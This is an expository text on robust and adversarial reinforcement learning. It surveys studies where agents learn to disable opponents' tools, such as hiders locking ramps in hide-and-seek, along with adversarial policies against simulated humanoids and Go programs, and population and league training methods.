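
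If a selfish agent always claims, a cooperative agent gets nothing by yielding and (1 − c)/2 by also claiming, which is a quarter of the unit when c is 0.5. Contesting every unit would be wasteful among honest partners, so Savcı's agents track how often each of the others has claimed. They trained against a growing collection of selfish opponents.

With no selfish agent present, the team collected at least 98% of the resource. When Savcı trained a new selfish agent to exploit the team, it took about 20% to 25% of what the team collected, compared with a fair share of 17%. It took everything from a team trained only to be fair. The selfish agent had learned to hold back for the first three-quarters of the game and claim near the end, when the others had little time to respond. An agent that claimed at every step, whatever the others did, was harder to deter, especially when contesting wasted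 most of the resource.

This defense barely hurts performance when partners are honest, but it works only if the agent can survive the first hostile action. In the exploding kitchen, that first action does all the damage, so the cooks have to keep their soups out of each other's reach from the start.

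## Disabling the opponent's tools

The cooks in the exploding kitchen protect themselves by keeping their soups out of the partner's reach, but the partner still has its tomatoes. In another kitchen, a cook might lock the tomatoes away, just as the cyclist could take the neighbor's hose instead of avoiding the ice. Both actions neutralize the adversary by reducing or removing its ability to do harm.

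The clearest case is OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, in which agents learned to lock away the ramps that their opponents used against them. The game is competitive self-play rather than robust reinforcement learning, since each team trained to beat the other, not to prepare for errors in the simulator. But the teams' rewards are opposed, as the agent's and the adversary's are in RARL, so the game shows another kind of defense that training against an opponent can produce.

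### The rules of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated play area with randomly placed walls and rooms. The area also had three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent could move, grab an object in front of it, or lock the object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

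A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 40% of them, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and nobody earns any reward. At each later step, the hiders earn 1 point if they are all out of sight and lose 1 point if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. Hiders who stay out of sight for the rest of the game after the preparation phase earn 144 points. Agents also lose 10 points for going too far outside the play area. Nothing else affects the reward, so agents earn nothing for touching, moving or locking an object.

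All the agents on both teams used copies of the same neural network, which learned by playing against itself. Each team therefore faced opponents that improved along with it.

### From shelters to locked ramps

The agents' behavior changed in stages. The counts below are approximate totals since the start of training.

| Games played | New behavior |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
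| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes in place |
| 100 million | Seekers move ramps up to the shelters and climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later (no count given) | Hiders lock every box before building |

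A shelter keeps the seekers out but leaves them with all their tools. To take away one of those tools, the hiders lock the ramps far away before the seekers can use them.

Since no reward depends directly on a ramp, the hiders have to learn that ramps matter from the outcomes of games. Early in training, hiders move and lock objects more or less at random. Once the seekers rely on ramps, hiders who happen to have locked one far away tend to stay hidden longer, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to this more likely. This works only if the algorithm gives enough weight to rewards that arrive much later. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.998, at which a reward 100 steps away counts for 82% of its full value. At 0.9, it would count for less than 0.01%.

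Baker and colleagues observed these behaviors directly by measuring the farthest that any box or ramp moved, counting the locked objects at the end of the preparation phase and of the game, and tracing the agents' paths in sample games. The hiders' return would have been a poor measure, because it kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes. Teams of one or two hiders probably often ran out of time to lock them all. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

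The seekers could ride boxes because a quirk in the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground. A seeker that stands on a box and grips it can therefore slide the box across the floor. The hiders had locked the ramps too far from the shelter for seekers to climb in from them, but a seeker could still use a locked ramp to climb onto a box. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage.

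With the default settings, agents took 34 hours and 132 million games to reach the ramp-locking stage, somewhat more than the count in the table. Agents trained with much smaller batches of experience never reached it. When the network that estimated returns during training could not see objects hidden from the agent, the seekers still learned to use ramps, but the hiders did not learn to lock them away within the same computing budget. Variety in the games also mattered. With one agent per team and no walls, the hiders only learned to run away, sometimes using boxes as movable shields.

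### Other ways to disarm the seekers

In a simpler version of the game, which had a single room in one corner, the agents could not lock the ramp. The hiders instead pulled it into the room with them and then blocked the doorways with boxes. This also kept the ramp from the seekers, so the behavior doesn't depend on a particular action such as locking.

In another version, the hiders disabled the seekers themselves. Three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, and lost 3 points for each piece the seekers collected. Only the hiders could move in the first 100 of the 200 steps, and they could not move in the last 60. The hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes, though Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around the food. The trap kept working after the hiders had to stop moving, which is probably why they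 favored it over guarding the food themselves.

In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the first four stages in a small version of the game with one room, two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Each game lasted 80 steps, and this time the agents could lock the ramp. The hiders' average return was about −20 while they only ran away, about 30 once they blocked the door, and about 25 after the seeker learned to use the ramp. In the last stage, the hiders moved the ramp into the room or far from its wall and locked it, and their return rose to about 40.

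The replication tested a new training method, which starts many games from situations in which the agents are likely to improve quickly, such as one with the hiders already near the box. With it, the agents reached all four stages with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed. Chen and colleagues also connect hide-and-seek to robust training by treating it as a zero-sum Markov game and looking for its equilibrium, at which a hider trained to win and a hider trained for the worst case have the same guaranteed return. Self-play that has not reached equilibrium gives no such guarantee.

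*AgentGarten* (2026), a more recent technical report from MirroS, lists no locking or removal of ramps by the hiders. In its experiment, a pretrained AI model plays both the hider and the seeker, and writes down lessons after every five games. The hiders were building shelters by round 4, and the seekers were using ramps by round 10. These round counts aren't comparable with OpenAI's game counts, because a pretrained model starts with knowledge of what a ramp is for.

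### Three conditions for disabling an opponent

An agent can learn to disable its opponent only if three conditions hold. The tools the opponent uses to do harm must be part of the environment, with a state that can change. The agent must be able to reach those tools and act on them. The opponent must also stay disabled long enough for the benefit to outweigh the time or reward the agent gave up to disable it.

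Standard RARL doesn't meet the first of these conditions, because Pinto and colleagues set a fixed limit on the adversary's force that nothing in the simulation can change. The Hopper agent has nothing to break, block or carry away, so the adversary can always push just as hard on the next step.

The seekers don't lose any actions either. A seeker can still try to drag a locked ramp, but the ramp won't move. The seekers need a ramp or a box to enter a well-built shelter, and the hiders can move both. A designer could give Hopper a similar opportunity by adding a track switch that halves the adversary's force limit. The agent might then learn to go out of its way to press the switch.

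Hide-and-seek suits this kind of defense unusually well. During the preparation phase, the hiders can move ramps without losing reward, and the seekers can't interfere. The seekers also can't undo the locks afterward. The agent that locked the door of its dark room met all three conditions too, since it could reach the door and the lock hampered its adversary on the next turn. The cooks did not meet them, because the onion cook could not take away its partner's tomatoes.

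### Knocking a rival out of play

The game Gathering gives more direct evidence that it matters how long the benefit of disabling an opponent lasts. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to collect apples worth 1 point each. Agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed a player from the game for a set time. Hits earned no points, but removing the rival left the shooter alone with the apples.

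After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often in settings where apples grew back slowly or a hit removed a player for longer. They also fired more often when their discount factor was higher, probably because the extra apples come only after the rival is gone. When apples were very plentiful, even these agents didn't learn to fire much, because one agent couldn't collect all the apples and so gained nothing by removing the other.

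Agents with larger neural networks also fired more. Leibo and colleagues think this is because hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples. An agent may therefore fail to learn how to disable an opponent even when it has the means to do so.

These results come from direct measurements of behavior, though Leibo and colleagues counted shots rather than hits. More than one motive could explain them. A longer removal gives the shooter more time alone, but it also makes being hit worse, which gives an agent a reason to shoot first. Gathering also isn't zero-sum, since both players can do well when apples are plentiful.

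### What a planner would pay for a fence

None of these experiments shows whether planning for the worst case makes an agent more willing to disable a hazard, but a calculation can show what to expect. For example, suppose the delivery robot that repeatedly crosses a yard by a short, slippery route or a long, safe one can also choose a fence that prevents all slips on the short route. A robust Markov decision process can include this option if the fenced yard has its own states, in which nature cannot cause a slip.

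With the fence, the short route earns 10 at every crossing, or 100 over the run at a discount factor of 0.9. The nominal planner expects 45 without the fence, so it would give up as much as 55 in reward to have it. The worst-case planner can guarantee only 30 without the fence, so it would give up as much as 70.

At a price of 60, only the worst-case planner buys the fence. If the nominal model is right, it ends up with 40, which is 5 less than the nominal planner earns without a fence, so by that measure the purchase is overcautious. But without the option to buy, the worst-case planner would have taken the long route and earned 30. The option therefore reduces the loss from its overcaution from 15 to 5.

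The long route also limits how much reward the worst-case planner will give up for the fence. Without it, the robot would have to use the short route, which has a worst case of −10 over the run, and the planner would give up as much as 110. The nominal planner would still give up at most 55, because it never used the long route. In this example, having a safe alternative gives the worst-case planner less reason to control its environment.

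If the fence wears out after n crossings, the most each planner would pay is

nominal: 55 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

worst-case: 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

At a price of 40, a fence must last at least 9 crossings for the worst-case planner to buy it, and at least 13 for the nominal planner.

So far, worst-case planning has strengthened the incentive to remove the hazard. Doubts about the fence can reverse this. Suppose that the fence may prove useless, that the designer knows only that the probability of this is at most q, and that the robot finds out before its first crossing. If the fence is useless, the worst-case planner falls back on the long route, worth 30. The most it would pay is then

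(1 − q) × 100 + q × 30 − 30 = 70(1 − q).

Once q exceeds about 0.21, the worst-case planner would give up less than 55, while a nominal planner that trusts the fence would still give up 55. If q is 0.5, the worst-case planner would give up only 35.

The reversal depends on uncertainty about the fence's chance of failure as well as on the chance itself. If both planners knew that the fence would fail with probability q, the nominal planner would give up at most 55(1 − q) for it, and the worst-case planner would give up at most 70(1 − q). The worst-case planner becomes less willing than the nominal planner only when it allows for a much higher chance of failure.

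Locking the ramps gave the hiders doubtful protection, since the seekers eventually found another use for the locked ramps. A hider that had allowed for this might have put less effort into locking ramps or locked the boxes from the start.

Worst-case planning can also weaken the incentive to disable tools by reducing the weight of later rewards, as the contamination model did for the early repair. If nature could move 1% of the probability to any state at each step of hide-and-seek, a reward 100 steps away would count for 30% of its full value instead of 82%, so hiders would have less reason to spend the preparation phase disabling ramps.

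### Defending a simulated network

Simulated network defense is a natural place to look for further cases because the attacker's tools are all inside the network. An attacker that controls one computer uses it to reach others, and a defender can take that computer back. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) examined two trained defenders from the public competition CAGE Challenge 2 in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*. A defender could remove an intruder that had only limited access, restore a computer to a known state, or set up decoy services for the attacker to waste its attempts on.

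Both defenders usually cleared an intrusion within one or two steps. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the attacks that would otherwise have immediately given the attacker full control of a computer. Restoring a computer lowers the defender's reward and removing an intruder doesn't, yet 65% to 70% of restorations were on computers where removal would have worked as well. More than half of one defender's actions were removals, and over 99% of those had no effect.

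When the attacker did nothing, both defenders also did nothing at almost every step and earned the best possible score. They avoided the overcaution seen in agents that defend against an absent adversary.

Claypoole and colleagues tracked each action and its effect, so the disabling is well documented. But the competition's designers provided actions made for disabling, and the defenders lost reward at every step for each computer under the attacker's full control, so they didn't have to discover that disabling was useful, as the hiders had to. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) also assigns the defender a decoy strategy. Neither study adds a second well-documented case, after the hiders, of agents learning to take away an opponent's tools without a direct reward for doing so.

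The attackers in both studies also followed fixed rules. In the CAGE competition, an attacker that failed against one service tended to repeat the attack, so a decoy could keep working long after a learning attacker might have moved on.

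## Defenses that work only against the adversary seen in training

An agent that has beaten its training adversary may have learned to handle a broad class of harm, or only the moves that adversary happened to make. In hide-and-seek, where both teams kept learning, a defense lasted only until the other team found a way around it. To check which of the two a finished agent has learned, researchers can freeze it and train a new adversary against it, as Littman did with his soccer players.

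### Pushing a robot from the other side

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran this check on a simulated four-legged robot walking forward on flat ground at 0.4 meters per second. An adversary could push the robot's body horizontally with up to 100 newtons along each axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. At first, the researchers let the adversary push toward only one side of the robot.

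This adversary made the robot fall every time. Four standard push tests with the same force limit, including one with full-strength pushes in random directions, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. When 100 volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the robot with pushes and steering commands, only three succeeded.

Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller against the adversary and trained a new adversary that could push toward either side. The robot fell again, and the new adversary mostly pushed in the direction the first had not been allowed to use. The researchers left this gap on purpose, which partly explains the result. But practice with pushes to one side did not prepare the robot well enough for pushes to the other, even though the two are roughly mirror images.

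More rounds of adversarial training can close such a gap. In another experiment, the controller had been trained only with pushes from roughly the front or back, and the first adversary toppled it by pushing left. After retraining, it resisted leftward pushes better, but a second adversary could still exploit its weakness to rightward ones. A second round of retraining improved its resistance to pushes in both directions.

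Retraining worked best on a much stronger controller, which had helped a team win a robotics competition in underground environments. The adversary could issue misleading speed commands, falsify the robot's reading of its own tilt by up to 3 degrees, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. Any two of these attacks together could topple the robot, but none could alone. Shi and colleagues retrained the controller with the adversary present 5% of the time. New adversaries then failed to topple the robot in simulation or in the real world, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. The robot followed speed commands about as accurately as before, so by that measure it had not become overcautious.

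A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, because each adversary tended to settle on a single way of attacking and could miss others. The outcome also depended on the adversary's reward. When Shi and colleagues rewarded an adversary only for lowering the controller's reward, as RARL does, it made the robot walk badly but did not topple it.

### Winning by lying on the ground

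An adversary can also win without applying any force. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied games between simulated humanoids, including one in which a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Both had trained against past versions of their opponent for at least 680 million steps, and the blocker won 47% of games. Gleave and colleagues then froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker won 86% of games without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

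Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behavior alone did not explain the runner's losses. The adversary had found body positions that disrupted the runner's neural network. To confirm this, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's observed position with a fixed, typical one. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, but it lost 78% of games against the ordinary blocker, up from 47% when it could see the blocker.

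Retraining the runner against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both kept more of its skill, though the ordinary blocker now won 57% of games.

New adversaries beat the retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. Like the first adversary, they lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner instead of merely confusing it, a change that win rates alone would not have shown. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because the adversary now had to get in the runner's way.

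### Ring-shaped traps in Go

The humanoids were less skilled than people, but superhuman agents can be exploited too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that defeats KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo badly misjudges this danger. The attack works even when KataGo uses up to 10 million search steps per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer.

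With no defense, KataGo lost 97% of games to this adversary when using 4,096 search steps per move, even though amateurs can beat the adversary.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, starts a small share of the program's practice games from positions that contain rings. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the third, they built a program that uses a transformer, a neural network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings.

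All three defenses held up against the original adversary. It won no games after the practice with rings, at most a few percent after the nine rounds, and 2.5% against the transformer. The table shows how new adversaries did.

| Defense | New adversary's method | Adversary's win rate | Program's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings | Getting the program to give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
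| Practice with rings, later version | A larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | A long ring, with many stones open to capture | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of training | A ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer | A ring around several small groups | 78% | 65,536 |

KataGo needs only about 64 search steps per move to play better than humans, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that the transformer program reaches top human level at about 32,768. Each program in the table used more steps than it needed to play at that level and still lost many of its games. The adversary in the first row used only 6% as much computing as training the program it attacked, and the one in the third row used less than 5%.

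Four of the five attacks were new versions of the old one. People barely notice the differences between the rings and find them all easy to defend against. The programs seem to have learned to recognize particular rings without learning the general rule that an opponent can surround and capture a ring.

The defenses did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps won only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. But over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, which limited how many attacks the defender could practice against.

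Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that practices only against copies of itself may never meet an opponent that builds rings on purpose.

### Training against several adversaries

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) use the example of a robot walking east in a crosswind to explain the problem with training against a single adversary. If the adversary always makes the wind blow from the north, the robot learns to push back toward the north. It may then lose its balance when the wind stops or comes from the south.

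An example with invented numbers shows how a second adversary helps. Suppose a robot must choose how to walk before it knows the wind's direction. Leaning into the wind earns 10, leaning the wrong way earns 0, and a careful upright gait earns 7 in either wind. Against a single adversary that blows from the north, the robot does best by leaning north. If the adversary switches sides, the robot switches its lean and never learns the careful gait. With two adversaries, one on each side and each equally likely to appear, leaning either way earns an average of 5, so the robot does better with the careful gait, which still earns 7.

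Vinitsky and colleagues' method, RAP, trains n adversaries, φ₁ to φₙ, and picks one at random for each run. The agent's objective is to

maximize over π the minimum over φ₁, …, φₙ of (1/n) Σ J(π, φᵢ).

The adversaries in the population start from different random networks, and the method does nothing else to keep them different. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, training against the population helped agents cope with changes in the dynamics about as well as domain randomization did, while training against a single adversary did not consistently help.

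The chasing robot in *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training* also benefited from variety. Its designers kept every escaping robot chosen for training and added four new ones in each later round. They set eight others aside for testing. The chaser caught these unfamiliar robots in 98% of trials, while a chaser trained against a single opponent caught them in 51%. That single opponent escaped by dodging sideways, and its chaser learned to counter this by running fast. The fast chaser had trouble with sharp turns. It caught a target on a winding path 65% of the time, compared with 97% for the chaser with varied training.

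None of the eight test robots had trained against the finished chaser, so this test was easier than a new attack would be. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) makes a similar point about RAP, which Vinitsky and colleagues tested with adversaries from other training runs. Czempin and Gleave instead measured how long a new adversary must train to beat a finished agent.

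In a game of laser tag on a grid, agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to new adversaries that had trained for an average of less than 15 million steps. Agents trained against populations of 20 to 80 opponents generally took longer to beat, though the results were noisy. In a second game, training against more than two opponents brought no significant further benefit. Every opponent trains for as long as the agent does, so training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as many steps as training the agent alone.

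### Updating only the most harmful adversaries

Averaging over a population can hide a weakness that few of its members exploit. Suppose that at some point in training, nine of ten adversaries blow from the north and one from the south. Leaning north then earns an average of 9, so the robot has no reason to learn the careful gait. If the average includes only the three adversaries that hurt the robot most, leaning north earns (0 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 6.7, and the careful gait is again the better choice because it earns 7.

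In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) keep a "herd" of ten adversaries. They train the agent on its average return against the three it performs worst against, and update only those three each time. Using three adversaries instead of one is meant to limit overcaution, since the single worst adversary may represent something very unlikely.

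They then trained ten new adversaries against each finished agent. Each cell in the table gives the normalized return, first undisturbed and then under this attack.

| Task | No adversary | RARL | RAP, ten adversaries | Herd of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.78 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.77 / 0.16 | 0.72 / 0.19 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.87 / 0.52 |
| Walker2D | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.84 / 0.34 | 0.43 / 0.34 | 0.84 / 0.68 |

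The herd gave the best protection in every task, with little or no loss of undisturbed return. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, RARL gave almost no protection against a new adversary. These agents used TRPO, and the herd's advantage depends partly on the learning algorithm. With a related algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), RARL matched the herd on Hopper, scoring 0.88 under attack compared with the herd's 0.87.

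Updating all ten adversaries worked less well than updating only the worst three. On Hopper, it lowered the undisturbed return from 0.95 to 0.86 and the return under attack from 0.84 to 0.63, although results under attack varied widely between runs. Surprisingly, the agent did badly even against the worst member of its own herd, which it had trained against. One possible reason is that an adversary that isn't updated keeps its old attack. If the agent forgets how to resist that attack, the adversary becomes one of the worst three and the agent trains against it again. When all ten keep changing, old attacks can disappear from training.

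### A league of past opponents

League training deliberately keeps old opponents. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids to play tag. One neural network learned both to chase and to escape by playing against a league of up to 32 saved opponents, nearly all of them past versions of itself. If the network beats an opponent with probability p, it meets that opponent with frequency proportional to (1 − p)², so an opponent it beats 20% of the time appears 64 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

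In the simulated games, Hogg and colleagues saw that the humanoids had learned to lunge, dodge and dive. The rules probably encouraged diving. A player loses 10 points for falling, but a tag earns the chaser 5 points and ends the game at once. A tag counts when the players come within half a meter of each other horizontally, so a chaser can dive without penalty if it gets that close before it counts as fallen.

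The network's rating against its past versions rose sharply over the first 5,000 rounds and then leveled off, but its behavior kept changing. Around round 19,000, the chaser got better at catching earlier escapers, and from about round 39,000 the escaper got better at avoiding earlier chasers. Hogg and colleagues interpret this as the two roles trading advantages. They trained only one network and rated it only against its own past versions, so the study doesn't show how it would perform against a new adversary. Some of its odd movements may exploit errors in how the simulator handles contact.

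### Fragility to other kinds of change

The new adversaries described so far have much the same powers as the old ones, but an agent may also face a kind of change that no adversary produced in training. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested such changes on agents that play Atari games from screen images. Two training methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, had made some of the agents robust to tiny changes in the pixels by penalizing the network if such a change could alter its choice of action.

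Korkmaz then changed the images in simpler ways, such as brightening or rotating them slightly. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness barely affected an ordinary agent but reduced a robust agent's score almost to the minimum. Korkmaz argues that adversarial changes mostly affect fine detail, while brightness affects the whole image, and that training against one kind of change can leave an agent more exposed to the other.

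The rest of the evidence is mixed. When Korkmaz used settings already known to defeat ordinary agents, most of the robust agents failed too, so those tests can't show which group is more fragile. Blurring was a clear exception: in the game BankHeist, it lowered the robust SA-DDQN agent's score by 0.3% and the ordinary agent's by 98%. A later paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe*, nevertheless reports that standard agents withstand natural changes and generalize better than robust ones.

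In the RobustRLlib benchmark, by contrast, robust methods outperformed standard ones overall. Both findings can be true, because the benchmark averages over many methods, some of which were trained on changes similar to those in the tests, while Korkmaz tested two methods on changes that neither was trained to handle.

A defense may carry over better when a new disturbance affects the agent in a similar way to the training adversary. RARL's Hopper coped better with changed friction after training against an adversary that reduced its foot's grip. The Atari agents had learned to withstand tiny pixel changes, which have little in common with brightening the whole screen.
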